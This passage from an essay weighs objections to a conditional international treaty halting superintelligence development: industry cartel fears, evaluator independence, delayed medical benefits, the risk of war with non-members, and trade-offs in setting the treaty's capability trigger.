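David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, fears that companies would gain the power instead. RedState, a conservative American website, quotes him accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also disputes METR's independence, alleging that it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. He tells the two companies to slow down on their own, since they set the frontier. But if Chinese models are as close behind as Stanford's figure suggests, the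 two companies do not set it alone. Any treaty that relies on a single evaluator should address his doubt about METR, and adding a second evaluator with no financial or personal ties to the companies would help.

Power may become concentrated even without a treaty. Kumari reports that Sam Altman named control by one person or company as one of AI's two main risks, and warns that other countries could lose influence if the United States and China set the pace. Miotti says his ban needs no global regulator, only a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. Such a coalition would still judge outsiders without giving them a vote. Drafters can leave out a joint laboratory and give smaller states seats on the council, but any treaty that controls chips will depend heavily on the few countries that make them.

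### Delaying the benefits

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that restricting AI could block the tools people need against pandemics, asteroid strikes or climate change. For example, an AI that could design a deadly virus might also help develop a universal vaccine. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up some benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

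A conditional treaty delays nothing until someone declares that its trigger has been met, and after that, exemptions for medical AI would protect much useful work. But some discoveries might need the general systems that a halt forbids, and a treatment that arrived later would not help people who had died waiting for it. The harm also grows with the length of the halt, so a treaty with no workable exit condition could do far more harm than intended. The argument in Persuasion is weaker against a short halt, because most of the threats it lists would still leave time to use AI afterwards.

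### Starting a war

If a country outside the treaty began a forbidden training run, members might threaten it, and it might hide or defend its data centres. Members could then attack on poor evidence, and the country could retaliate. Since no such treaty exists, nobody can say how often this would happen.

Supporters reply that a race could also lead to war. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage and attacks on its data centres. TheZvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks that a country about to face a rival's superintelligence might consider preventive war. The essay *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional treaty to avoid this instability.

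A treaty would reduce the danger between members if it let them inspect each other and correct mistakes before anyone attacked, but it could increase the danger for non-members. The notes to the treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies compare a non-member's creation of even one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. A government that believed this would accept a considerable risk of ordinary war to stop a non-member from building one. Declaring that the treaty's trigger had been met could make the crisis worse, because every government would learn that a rival might be close to building a superintelligence.

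Drafters could require a joint finding and a period of sanctions before any attack, or leave force out. Under either approach, the treaty would have no reliable way to stop an outsider, and a frightened member could still attack on its own authority.

### When the remedies conflict

A lower trigger reduces late detection but produces more false alarms. If capability doubles every four months, halving the trigger starts the halt four months earlier, and halving it repeatedly brings the treaty close to an immediate ban. Faster reporting avoids much of this problem, but it needs testers inside companies from the start, which gives rival governments more opportunity to spy. Stopping everyone at once protects honest developers but makes countries that are behind less willing to join.

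Better drafting could remove much of the incentive to race, hide results or stockpile chips, and a treaty doesn't need a single world laboratory. Any treaty that eventually stops frontier development will delay some benefits and keep the leading country from extending its lead. Stopping outsiders as well may require force. An immediate ban has the same drawbacks, and they would begin as soon as it took effect.
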